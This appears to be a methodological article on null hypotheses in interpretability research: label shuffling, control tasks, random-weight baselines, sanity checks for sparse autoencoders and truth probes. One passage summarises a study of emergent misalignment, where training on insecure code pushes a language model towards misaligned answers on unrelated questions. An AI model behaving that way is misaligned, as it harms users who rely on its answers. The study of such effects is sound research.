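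The network classified 22.6% of the 1,000 test trials correctly, where guessing gives 10%. Kwon and colleagues shuffled the test labels 100,000 times and compared each shuffle with the same 1,000 predictions. The median accuracy was 10.0% and the 99th percentile was 12.2%, so a network needed 12.3% for a p-value of 0.01. No shuffle reached 22.6%, which gives p = 1/100,001. The binomial formula gives almost the same cut-off. The experimenters showed the digits in a pseudorandom order, which the shuffles imitate, so the experiment's design largely determines chance accuracy.

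Shuffling the test labels while keeping the predictions fixed tests whether this trained network beats chance on the test data. Refitting on shuffled labels tests whether the whole training procedure gets more out of the real labels than out of meaningless ones. The first test is valid only if the test labels played no part in training or selection. Kwon and colleagues used their test labels once, to choose among four equally good networks, but they took the one nearest the median, so this hardly matters. The first test would not be valid on their validation run, where accuracy averaged 26.8%. Part of the gap from 22.6% may come from having used that run's labels to choose the network, and shuffling them under fixed predictions would not account for this advantage. In cross-validation, every label is used to train some of the probes, so the analyst has to refit.

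Refitting also centres the null distribution correctly, and the centre is not always 0.5. Mozaffari and Nadi (2026), in *Characterizing Scanpath Decoding Pipelines with Perturbation Profiles*, simulated classifiers of eye movements with no signal. When each person had a single label and the researchers ranked the scores from all folds together, AUROC averaged 0.43 to 0.44, and 0.39 when one class was much rarer. If a fold holds out many positives, the training data have fewer, and the classifier tends to give lower scores to everything. Its positives then rank below negatives from other folds. An AUROC of 0.5 with the real labels could therefore be better than chance. Shuffled runs have the same bias if the analyst refits the classifier. Calculating AUROC within each fold removes most of this bias.

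### What to shuffle

Labels have to be shuffled in the same units in which they were assigned. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (Zare, 2026) applies this rule to electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages from electrodes on the scalp. Zare trained linear probes on the activations of large networks that other groups had pretrained on EEG recordings. The probe on one of these networks, BIOT, had to distinguish 36 people with Alzheimer's disease from 29 healthy people. The recordings formed 13,170 four-second segments, each labelled with the diagnosis of the person recorded.

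Zare shuffled the 65 diagnoses, copied each person's new diagnosis to all of that person's segments, and refitted the probe in the same folds. The AUROC with the original diagnoses was 0.836. The 100 shuffles averaged 0.503 with a standard deviation of 0.073, and none reached 0.836, so p = 1/101, or 0.0099.

Shuffling the segments one by one would have produced a far narrower null distribution. For independent items, the standard deviation of AUROC under the null hypothesis is

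√[(n1 + n2 + 1) / (12 × n1 × n2)].

The standard deviation of the AUROC under chance is about 0.005 for 13,170 independent segments in two groups of similar size. For 36 and 29 independent people it is 0.073, the same as the spread that Zare measured. An AUROC of 0.55 would therefore be ten standard deviations above chance if the segments were independent, but less than one if only the people were.

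Telling Alzheimer's disease from frontotemporal dementia was harder. With 59 people, the BIOT probe had an AUROC of 0.687 against a null of 0.498 ± 0.090, and one of the 100 shuffles matched or beat it (p = 0.0198). A probe on REVE, a larger network, had an AUROC of 0.670 against a null of 0.517 ± 0.106, and nine shuffles matched or beat it (p = 0.099). That test used one average set of activations per person. Zare's main REVE result on this task, an AUROC of 0.767, came from a probe on individual segments, for which Zare reports no shuffle test.

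The number of shuffles limits these results too. Zare ran six tests, and four of them gave a p-value of 0.0099, the lowest possible with 100 shuffles. Holm's method would require the smallest of the six p-values to be at most 0.0083, so none of the tests would pass. One of those real scores lies 29 standard deviations above its null mean and could have passed with 119 shuffles.

That score comes from recordings of 23 children with epilepsy, where the probe had to separate segments during a seizure from other segments. Every child had both kinds, so Zare shuffled the labels within each child, which preserves each child's share of seizure segments. Mozaffari and Nadi give a rule of this kind for every data set they analyse:

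| What the label describes | What they shuffle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Whole people, with all their trials | Native or non-native reader |
| A passage of several pages | Passages within each person | Whether the reader answered its questions well |
| A single trial | Trials within each person | Which task the person was doing |
| Half of a recording | The two halves within each recording | Earlier or later half |
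| An answer about one of two computer programs | Answers within each program | Correct or wrong |

The last row shows how much the choice can matter. Programmers read two short programs and answered a question about each. A classifier that used only the extent and shape of the area they looked at predicted whether they answered correctly, with an AUROC of 0.72. But most of the wrong answers were about one of the programs, whose code had a different shape on the screen. When Mozaffari and Nadi shuffled the answers within each program, the AUROC still averaged 0.71, so the classifier had mainly detected which program a person was reading. Shuffling answers across both programs would have broken the link between program and correctness, centred the null near 0.5, and made 0.72 look like evidence about comprehension.

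Items may not be exchangeable even within the right group. A seizure can last many seconds, so seizure segments come in runs, and neighbouring segments resemble each other. Shuffling segments one at a time breaks up these runs and probably makes Zare's null distribution for the epilepsy data, 0.502 ± 0.010, too narrow. Shuffling whole stretches of recording as blocks would be safer. The conclusion would still hold if the true spread were five times as wide, because the real AUROC of 0.793 would be almost six standard deviations above chance.

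### A threshold for every layer

Researchers often train a probe at each layer to find where information first appears. Rahimimovassagh, Brown and colleagues did this in *One Mistake, Three Layers* (2026) with Boltz-1, a network that predicts the structure of proteins together with the molecules that bind to them. The probes had to identify which of a protein's residues (its building blocks) line a binding pocket. The researchers scored the probes by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.07 for a random one, because about one residue in fifteen lines a pocket.

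They shuffled the labels within each protein 100 times, keeping its number of pocket residues the same, and refitted the probe at all 48 layers each time. They set each layer's threshold at the 96th-lowest of the 100 resulting values, which gives a false alarm rate of 5/101 at each layer.

But a curve with 48 layers has 48 chances to cross a threshold. To measure this effect, the researchers applied each shuffle to every layer, which produced 100 complete curves with no signal. They compared each curve with thresholds calculated from the other 99. The last column shows the results expected if the layers were independent.

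| Rule for reporting a signal | Shuffled curves that passed | If layers were independent |
|---|---|---|
| One layer above its threshold | about 70% | 91% |
| Three layers in a row | 12–17% | about 0.5% |
| Five layers in a row | 4–7% | below 0.01% |

Neighbouring layers tend to cross the threshold together, as neighbouring voxels do in a brain scan. This makes it somewhat less likely that any layer crosses, but makes runs of three far more common. In a simulation with strongly correlated layers and a weak signal that began at layer 20, the three-layer rule placed the start at layer 1, while the five-layer rule correctly placed it at layer 20. A researcher who only wants to know whether any layer carries information can use max-T, which doesn't need a run length.

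On the real labels, the probes scored above the threshold at every layer. The thresholds lay between 0.083 and 0.097, while even in the hardest group of proteins the median score was 0.230 at the layer used for comparison. The rule therefore put the start at the first layer for all four groups and did not distinguish between them. As with seizures, the thresholds may be slightly low, because pocket residues tend to lie close together and shuffling scatters them, but the margin is wide enough that this would not change the result.

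### Control tasks

A probe can also score well by recognising items from its training data and recalling their labels. This worried researchers who looked for grammar in language models, because many English words nearly always have the same part of speech. A probe that identified the word "dog" could memorise that it is a noun. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well probes can memorise labels. For their control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag from the real task's 45 tags and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. The model could not have learned these arbitrary tags beforehand, so the probe had to learn them itself. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

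They tested linear probes and small neural networks with one hidden layer on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network scored 0.1 percentage points higher on the real task, but it was also much better at learning random labels. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech in an accessible form.

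A control task resembles a permutation test in which the word is the unit, but in Hewitt and Liang's data the same words occur in training and testing. The control accuracy shows how much a probe can gain from memorising those words. Zare's folds, by contrast, kept each patient on one side of the split, so memorising patients could not help, and the null stayed near 0.5. Selectivity is a difference between two accuracies and doesn't come with a p-value.

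Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected to the idea behind it. Hewitt and Liang had asked whether the activations encode linguistic structure or the probe has just learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues call this a "false dichotomy", because a probe can learn the task from the activations only if they contain the information. They propose to measure that information directly, as

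I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R),

where H(T) is the uncertainty about a word's tag beforehand and H(T | R) is what remains once the activations are known. A probe's average error, measured as cross-entropy, can overestimate the remaining uncertainty but never underestimate it. Every probe therefore gives a lower bound on the information, and the most accurate probe gives the best bound. On this view, choosing a weaker probe because it memorises less only makes the estimate worse. They add that memorising words is part of knowing a language.

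Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that their argument also undermines probing itself. A model computes its activations from the sentence, so the activations can't contain more information about grammar than the sentence does, and under a mild assumption they contain exactly as much. A perfect probe would then reveal something about English but nothing about the model. Researchers usually want to know how easily the information can be extracted. Pimentel and colleagues agree that this matters but say that ease of extraction still lacks a good definition. Selectivity is a crude attempt to measure it, and I(T; R) doesn't measure it.

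Pimentel and colleagues disagree with Hewitt and Liang more about method than about parts of speech. They compared BERT, another language model from 2018, with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence. BERT provided more information about parts of speech than fastText in only five of eleven languages, and in English the gain was 4.4% of the initial uncertainty. Most of the information about a word's part of speech comes from the identity of the word, as Hewitt and Liang had suspected.

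A more practical difficulty is that control accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested probes on the control task using GPT-2 and a copy with random weights. A linear probe's control accuracy was 48.8% on the trained model and 35.8% on the random copy, while a neural network probe's was 69.6% and 45.7%. The trained model apparently makes words easier to identify, which makes their random labels easier to learn.

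Hewitt and Liang's figures show the same dependence. Their linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on its first, but its selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4. Its control accuracy was therefore 65.2% on the second layer, compared with 71.2% on the first. The second layer may represent parts of speech better, or it may just make word identity harder to read.

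Selectivity can also mislead in comparisons between methods. Li and colleagues tested an alternative to probes that learns a prefix for the model's input and reads the answer from the model's output. This method had the lowest selectivity of the three, but on the random copy of GPT-2 it learned almost nothing about real parts of speech, while the ordinary probes learned a good deal.

Mehrafarin and Konstas adapted the idea to models that reason step by step. They took the activations at one position in a model's written reasoning and copied them into a run where the model had to answer the same question immediately. They labelled the activations "recovering" if the model then answered correctly and "failed" if it didn't. Linear probes predicted these labels with an average AUROC of 0.84 across 25 tasks for LLaMA 3.1 8B. But activations from earlier positions recover the answer more often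 than those from later ones, so a probe might only be detecting the position.

They therefore gave each position a fixed random label, where Hewitt and Liang had given one to each word. Control probes trained on these labels had an average AUROC of 0.62. They also shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate, and the control probes then reached only 0.55. The success rates of the positions therefore account for about 0.05 of AUROC above chance. Probes trained on the real labels scored 0.28 higher than those trained on the shuffled labels, and the difference was positive for all 50 probes, which covered 25 tasks in each of two models.

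A probe that could only tell easy questions from hard ones would also beat this within-position shuffle. Some questions are probably easy enough that many positions recover the answer, and shuffling each position separately breaks that pattern. Comparing positions within a single question would rule out this explanation. The control probes also reused the penalties that suited the real labels, which may have slightly lowered their scores. Without a null distribution, it is hard to interpret the smallest differences, such as 0.04 on a task where the real AUROC was 0.52.

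### Related, computed or used

A significant result shows that the labels and the activations are related. Text probes often pass this test easily because activations carry over information from the input. With enough data, a probe for almost any property that a reader could infer from the sentence will pass. In Zhao's study, a probe that used only counts of words and word pairs, with no language model, had an R² of 0.44, which would surely pass the same test. The test also does not show that training the model produced the relation. The BIOT probe for Alzheimer's disease passed with an AUROC of 0.836, but a probe on a copy of BIOT with random weights reached 0.835.

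The permutation test in MegNIST establishes that the recordings differ between digits, but it also can't establish that the difference comes from inner speech. The volunteer could see each digit while silently repeating its name, so the network may have used the brain's response to the printed shape. Kwon and colleagues found that scrambling the sensors lowered accuracy at around 100 and 170 milliseconds after the digit appeared, which they associate with vision, and most at 242 milliseconds, which they associate with recognising words. Trials in which the volunteer looked at digits without naming them would help to separate saying a digit from seeing it.

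Finally, a model might not use information that a probe can read. Researchers often test this by deleting the direction the probe found and checking whether the model's answers get worse. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, trained small networks on tasks such as tracking whether a string of bits has contained an odd number of ones so far. After Jiang deleted the probe's direction, a newly fitted probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 cases. Jiang explains this with an example in which two coordinates hold the same value. Deleting one disables the original probe, but a new probe can read the other. The model's answers will get worse only if it relied on the deleted copy, but the information remains in either case.

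Jiang then deleted further directions until linear probes could no longer decode the information. Two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their relative accuracy, but lost less than 3% when the same number of random directions were deleted. These models did depend on the information, or on something that the deletion removed with it. But in every pretrained model Jiang studied, probes decoded the information best several layers after the layer where deleting it did the most damage.

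## Trained networks compared with random ones

To find out whether training put the information into a network's activations, researchers keep the labels as they are and randomise the network's weights. A test with shuffled labels can't show this. Zare's probe for Alzheimer's disease did almost as well on a copy of BIOT with random weights as on the trained model.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats this comparison as a hypothesis test. The analyst generates many random networks with the same architecture as the trained one and applies the whole method to each. For probes, this means training a new probe on each network's activations. The trained network's rank among the random ones gives a p-value, using the same formula as for shuffled labels.

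The p-value depends on how the analyst generates the random networks, because they are the reference family. The paper uses "dead salmon" to mean an explanation that a method returns for a system known to lack the mechanism in question. Some dead salmon can remain even if the test uses fully random networks, because a random network compared with 100 others still ranks in the top five about 5% of the time. The paper's statement that none can remain is therefore slightly too strong.

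### Three tasks, each with 100 random networks

The paper applies the test to three tasks, each with 100 random networks and ten-fold cross-validation. For sentiment, the researchers took 1,000 sentences from film reviews, averaged BERT's activations over each sentence and trained a linear probe at every layer to tell positive from negative. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but at no layer did they do significantly better than probes trained on randomly reinitialised copies of BERT. At the 0.05 level, at least five of the 100 random networks matched or beat BERT at each layer. BERT's lead over the random networks tended to grow in the later layers.

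Random networks score well because they still give each word its own vector. BERT's vectors have 768 dimensions, and the cosine between two random vectors of that size is typically about 0.04 (0 means perpendicular, 1 means parallel), so different words remain easy to tell apart. Each layer adds its output to its input, so much of a word's vector remains after a pass through random layers. The average of a sentence's vectors is then roughly a record of its words, and a probe can learn that "awful" usually appears in negative reviews.

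The test on parts of speech used 500 sentences and a probe on each word's activations. BERT's accuracy was highest in the middle layers, and only those layers stayed significantly above the random networks. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech. But as Hewitt and Liang's control tasks suggested, a probe can get most of the answers right by recognising the word, and it can do that in a random network too. The random networks show how much of the score comes from the input, and the paper recommends reporting how much the trained network adds. It also suggests trying a task whose answer a linear probe can't read from the words. Jiang's task of tracking whether a string of bits has contained an odd number of ones would probably qualify.

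For the third task, the probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using activations from Pythia-160m, a small language model. The researchers kept the trained embeddings, which are the input vectors for words and word fragments, and randomised only the layers above them. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, perhaps because fragments such as "-ville" already suggest a region. In the randomised network, R² fell to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained model's final layers scored significantly higher than the random ones, and the paper concludes that the model learns to encode spatial information beyond what is in the embeddings.

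To show that the trained blocks build spatial structure, their score has to exceed 0.45, which is about what they would score if they passed the embeddings along unchanged. Scoring higher than random blocks is not enough, because random blocks damage the information they receive and would score lower even than blocks that changed nothing.

The paper reports a Z of about 25 for the final layers, meaning that the trained score is about 25 standard deviations above the random networks' mean. If the random networks' scores followed a normal distribution, the probability of a score at least that high would be about 3 × 10^-138. But the smallest p-value that 100 random networks can give is 1/101, or 0.0099, and 100 networks are too few to show the distribution's shape that far from its mean. Without assuming a shape, we could say only that the probability is at most 1/626 (by Cantelli's inequality),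 and even that requires the true mean and standard deviation, which 100 networks only estimate. With Holm's correction for 12 layers, no result could be significant with fewer than 239 random networks.

A Z of 25 can also come from a modest effect if the random networks' scores vary little. If the trained score were 0.45, its lead over the random networks' mean would be 0.07 and their standard deviation would be only 0.003. Networks that share the same embeddings may well get scores that similar.

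### What to randomise

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several ways to build random substitutes for a trained network. The substitutes preserve different properties of the trained network, so it may beat one kind but not another.

| What the analyst changes | What stays the same | What a better score for the trained network suggests |
|---|---|---|
| All the weights | Architecture and input text | Training made the property easier to read |
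| The blocks, but not the embeddings | The above, plus whatever the embeddings learned | Trained blocks preserve or add more than random blocks do |
| One block | The rest of the trained network | The result depends on what that block learned |
| The orientation of the activations, by a random rotation | All distances and angles between activations | The property lines up with particular neurons |
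| The stage of training, by using an earlier checkpoint | Everything learned up to that point | Later training made the difference |

Rotating the activations is useless as a null for an ordinary linear probe. If a rotation turns every activation x into Qx, a probe with weights Qw makes the same predictions as the original probe with weights w. Qw and w also have the same length, so the usual penalty on large weights doesn't change. Every rotated copy therefore ties with the original, and the p-value is 1. Rotations suit claims about single neurons, such as the claim that one neuron responds to place names.

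Earlier checkpoints can show when a property appears during training. But each one is trained from the one before, so they are not exchangeable with the finished network, and that network's rank among them is not a p-value.

Reinitialising a block can mean returning it to its weights from the start of training or drawing new random ones. *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (2026) compares the two methods on layers. A layer can fall to chance accuracy with new random weights yet keep working with its starting weights. Performance improved when the researchers gave the new weights the signs of the starting weights, and they infer that the pathways through the network change little during training. The starting weights are therefore related to the trained network, and a test that restores them removes less than it seems to.

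An analyst can also require a result to pass several nulls at once. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) does this for networks trained on gene data. Its weakest null shuffles each feature of the activations separately across genes, which destroys almost all structure. A much stricter one shuffles the labels only among pairs of genes with similar activity patterns and similar numbers of connections. In the final check, the real result must exceed the 95th percentile of every null, which prevents researchers from reporting only the null that is easiest to beat.

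For some statistics, a random network is the wrong comparison. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) examines why training a language model on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it misbehave on unrelated questions. One experiment used gradients, which give how fast and in which direction a quantity changes as the weights change, to test whether the first training step on insecure code already pushes the model towards misaligned answers. Nadaf rejected random weights as a null because gradients in a random network are orders of magnitude larger, so the statistic would reflect "the numerics of a broken network".

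Nadaf's results show how much the comparison depends on the choice of null. The cosine between the training step and the direction that favours misaligned answers was 0.019 for insecure code. That was thousands of times the 0.000003 for a random direction, but well below the 0.032 found when Nadaf kept the same code and scrambled which answer belonged to which prompt. Nadaf therefore relied on a paired comparison with the same code presented as teaching material. Insecure code pushed harder towards misaligned answers in 69% of 75 groups of prompts, and a sign-flip test gave p = 0.0001, the lowest value the test could return.

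The objection is weaker for linear probes, which can rescale the activations they receive. But it applies to any measure of a network's task performance, because a random language model can't predict text.

### One random network or many

A study that reports one random network per trained network provides a baseline but no null distribution. *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) measured how closely two sets of activations line up in four models that process images and text. In a test with noise, the trained models scored between 0.75 and 0.99, and versions with random weights scored between 0.62 and 0.74. Depending on the model, the random version's score was 64% to 90% of the trained one's, so architecture seems to account for much of the score, although the paper concludes that the high scores come from the trained weights and are not a general property of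 the architecture.

The smallest gap between a trained network and its random version was 0.745 against 0.669. Whether 0.076 is a large gap depends on how much random networks vary, and measuring that takes more than one random network. By the rank formula, beating one random network gives a p-value of 1/2. All four trained models beat their random versions, which would happen by chance 1 time in 16 if the four comparisons were independent.

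*Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) shows how much this variation can matter. It compared networks trained on children's stories, networks trained on code and networks with random weights, scoring each by how well its activations matched human brain responses to language. On one benchmark, the story networks beat the code networks by 0.053 (95% confidence interval 0.046 to 0.060, p = 0.00000002). They beat the random networks by slightly more, 0.057, but with a much wider interval (0.022 to 0.092, p = 0.018). After Holm's correction for the study's 12 comparisons, no trained network was significantly better than the random ones on any benchmark.

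The details of the t test suggest that there were only about three random networks. Random networks need no training, so researchers can usually produce many more of them than trained ones.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to break another network's activations into many features. Its encoder turns an activation into a long list of numbers, nearly all zero. Each position in the list is called a latent. The decoder has one direction for each latent and rebuilds the activation as a sum of these directions, weighted by the numbers in the list. Researchers hope that each latent responds to a single recognisable concept.

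An SAE can have tens of thousands of latents, so researchers usually have a language model write a short description of each one from passages that activate it. A model then uses the description to predict where the latent activates in other passages, and the accuracy of these predictions is the latent's auto-interpretability score.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compared these scores on trained and random versions of Pythia, a family of language models, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They used three kinds of random network:

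- the network as it was before training
- a network with new random weights, drawn to match the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix
- the same, but with the trained embeddings left in place

They also ran a control in which a word got a new random vector every time it occurred. They trained SAEs on each version and scored 100 latents from each SAE.

In many settings, the random networks scored close to the trained model, while the control scored near chance. Unlike in the random networks, a word in the control has no consistent vector, so word identity again seems to explain most of the result. For example, one latent in a random network responded to the word "small" in all of its top examples. The language model described it as responding to adjectives of size. That description sounds like a concept and would predict the latent's activations fairly well.

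The SAEs also reconstructed the random networks' activations about as well as the trained model's. Heap and colleagues give two possible reasons, which they tested on artificial data. The first is that random weights preserve sparsity. If an activation x is a sparse combination of features, x = Dz with most of z equal to zero, then multiplying it by random weights W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the features' directions but not which features are active, so an SAE has just as much structure to find. The second is that random layers may create sparsity themselves. SAEs fitted the output of small random networks better even when the input was plain noise. They don't settle which effect matters more in language models.

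Random networks whose weights matched the trained model's in mean and variance resembled the trained model more than its untrained starting point did, possibly because training changes the overall size of the weights. Comparing the trained model only with that starting point would have shown a larger gap.

Heap and colleagues also found a measure that does separate trained from random networks, which is how widely each latent's activation is spread over different words. In the trained model, the spread increased in later layers, and some latents that responded to many words still had accurate explanations, such as one for words about economic development and growth. In random networks, most latents responded to one or a few words at every depth, and those with a wider spread tended to have poor explanations. The average auto-interpretability score doesn't show this difference because a latent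 for a single word is easy to explain.

Heap and colleagues cite two earlier studies that found clear gaps between trained and random networks. In a 2023 study by Bricken and colleagues, auto-interpretability scores distinguished trained from random networks with a single layer. In a 2024 study by Karvonen and colleagues, SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in random ones. The first result fits Heap and colleagues' own finding that the gap narrowed as the Pythia models grew. They suggest that chess differs from language because rare words often correspond to concepts, whereas useful chess concepts such as a fork need not be rare.

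Heap and colleagues repeated their measurements with five random seeds, but only for the smallest model. With five random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/6. Even a lower p-value would not establish their claim that trained and random networks have similar scores. That would require an estimate of the gap with a margin of error, which the measurements on larger models don't provide.

### Autoencoders with frozen random parts

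Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE. In one baseline, they fixed the decoder's directions at random values and trained only the encoder. In another, they fixed the encoder's weights and trained the decoder and the activation thresholds. They also tried a "soft-frozen" decoder, whose directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values.

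The table gives averages over three training runs for one type of SAE on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a language model from Google. Explained variance is the share of the activations' variance that the SAE reconstructs. The probing columns give the accuracy of a probe that uses only the one or five latents that best match a concept. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.50.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
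|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Causal editing tests whether editing a few latents changes one fact without changing others. For example, an edit to "Paris" might make the model place the city in Japan while still giving French as its language.

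Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match fully trained SAEs, but no single baseline does so on every measure. Their summary compares the trained SAE with the frozen decoder on probing accuracy and with the soft-frozen decoder on editing score. Choosing the best of several baselines for each measure favours the baselines, much as choosing the best layer favours a probe. In their t tests, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, in 21 of 30 for probing with one latent and in 20 of 30 for editing.

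These tests compared three training runs with three others. There are only 20 ways to divide six runs into two groups of three, so the smallest p-value a permutation test could give is 0.05. The t tests can give smaller p-values because they assume the results follow a bell curve. With only three runs in each group, a test can also easily miss a real difference.

The probing result still weakens the case for citing such scores as evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features. With one latent, the frozen decoder kept 87% of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing. Korznikov and colleagues note that among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance.

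The interpretability scores are weaker evidence because they depend on when a latent activates. The encoder determines this, and the soft-frozen SAE has a fully trained encoder. Its latents averaged 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the trained SAE. Only the frozen-encoder baseline makes activation patterns random, and just 30% or so of its latents scored above 0.7.

The soft-frozen decoder's directions can also move substantially towards a feature during training. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that point, while two random directions in this model typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has almost no chance of lying within the permitted range of any starting direction, which rules out an exact match but not a partial one. However, when they tightened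 the limit to 0.95, which allows a cosine of at most 0.31 with a perpendicular feature, the editing score fell only from 0.728 to 0.681.

Editing scores should be measured from about 0.5, because the score averages success at changing the target fact with success at preserving the others, and an edit that does nothing gets about 0.5. On another language model, Llama-3-8B, one frozen SAE failed completely, with an explained variance of 0.000 and probing accuracy of 0.500, yet its editing score was 0.485. The fully trained SAE of the same type scored 0.527 on that model, so there was little improvement for a baseline to match. In the table, the frozen decoder's gain over 0.5 was only a quarter of the trained SAE's.

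One possible objection is that groups of latents represent concepts together, which tests of single latents would miss. Korznikov and colleagues respond that researchers usually label and edit latents one at a time, and that the best baseline was only 3% to 8% behind even when the probe used five latents. But the trained SAE's lead over the best baseline in the table grows from 0.029 with one latent to 0.052 with five, which gives the objection some support. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on the method.

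They also tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, where they could check which features each SAE found. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%, and 99.9% when all features were equally common. But on Gemma's activations, the frozen versions of TopK were again competitive with the trained one.

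## Truth probes and concept vectors compared with random directions

A linear probe consists of a direction in activation space and a cut-off. To test whether the probe's direction does better than an arbitrary one, researchers can score random directions on the same network and labels. On some tasks, random directions do much better than guessing, so comparing the probe with 50% makes it look better than it is.

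### A truth probe trained without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which looks for a direction that separates true statements from false ones without using any labels. They write out each yes-no question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and run a language model on both versions. A linear probe converts the activations into two probabilities: p₊ that the "Yes" version is true, and p₋ that the "No" version is true. Training minimises the average of

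(p₊ + p₋ − 1)² + min(p₊, p₋)².

Exactly one version is true, so the two probabilities should add up to 1. The first term penalises any departure from this. A probe could meet this condition by always giving 0.5, so the second term pushes the smaller probability towards zero. The trained probe's output is "Yes" if p₊ is larger than p₋.

This loss doesn't measure whether a probe's answers are right. A probe that gives every true version 0.9 and every false version 0.1 has a loss of 0.01, and swapping those two values makes every answer wrong without changing the loss. The evaluation therefore reverses all of a probe's answers if fewer than half are right.

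Fabien Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, applied the same rule to untrained probes with random weights. He used two language models: UnifiedQA, an 11-billion-parameter model trained to answer questions, and GPT-J, trained only to predict the next word. He ran each experiment with ten random seeds. On some easy datasets, the random probes averaged about 75% accuracy. CCS did better, and on UnifiedQA a single CCS probe trained on all the datasets together reached 92%.

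Roger kept only datasets on which a probe trained with labels reached at least 90% accuracy. This selection also favours random probes, because the answers in those datasets are easy to read from the activations. A CCS author replied that random probes probably do less well on most models and datasets, and recalled seeing them score near chance in one narrow setting.

### How much the flipping is worth

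Suppose a probe guesses the answers to 100 questions, half of which have the answer "Yes". Its accuracy averages 50%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Flipping turns 46% into 54% and leaves 54% alone, so the average after flipping is 50% plus the average distance from 50%. For n questions this is about

0.5 + 0.4/√n,

which gives 54% for 100 questions, 59% for 20 and 51% for 1,000. A guesser could average 75% only on a test of two or three questions. Flipping also doubles the chance of reaching any given score above 50%, so on 100 questions the smallest score with p < 0.05 rises from 59 to 61.

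The other 21 points have to come from structure in the activations that is related to the answers and that many directions share. CCS's answer depends only on the difference between the activations for the two versions. If the correct answer shifts this difference one way for "Yes" and the opposite way for "No", almost any direction will pick up part of the shift. Assuming normal noise spread over many dimensions, random probes average

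1/2 + arctan(√r)/π

after flipping, where r is the variance due to the correct answer divided by the variance due to everything else. With r = 1 this is 75%. So random probes could average 75% if the correct answer accounted for half the variance in these differences. That seems possible for a model trained to answer questions, since the two versions differ only in the answer word.

An untrained probe that gets 75 out of 100 right easily passes a test with shuffled labels, so passing doesn't show that CCS training helped. To find out what the training adds, we need to rank the CCS probe among random probes scored under the same rule, including flipping.

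The average accuracy of random probes isn't enough to work out where CCS ranks among them. The CCS author who replied to Roger pointed out that going from 75% to 95% accuracy means five times fewer errors. But in the calculation above with r = 1, the accuracies of random probes are spread evenly between 50% and 100%, so one random probe in ten would reach 95%. Real activations may produce a narrower spread, and Roger judged from the plotted results that CCS did better than lucky random probes would. Ten random probes on one dataset can't give a p-value below 1/11, or about 0.09. Random probes need no training, though, so a researcher can score thousands of them once the activations are saved.

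### Twenty directions that work

Roger also ran CCS 20 times, requiring each new direction to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones. For probes trained on all the datasets together, accuracy fell only slightly over the 20 rounds. On UnifiedQA, excluding the first direction lowered it from 92% to 91%. CCS therefore doesn't identify a unique truth direction, and Roger concluded that it may be hard to work out which direction, if any, corresponds to the model's beliefs.

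Twenty perpendicular directions may all contain the same information, as in Jiang's example of two coordinates that hold the same value, so they need not be twenty different features. The CCS author suspected something similar here, that there were two well-separated clusters with many possible boundaries between them.

Roger found that deleting the single direction from the average false activation to the average true one reduced the accuracy of both CCS and supervised probes to about 50%. The CCS author took this as a sign that there is just one truth-like feature. This is weak evidence, because giving any two groups the same average usually stops a linear classifier from telling them apart, as another commenter showed with artificial data. Checking whether the 20 probes get the same questions wrong would be more informative.

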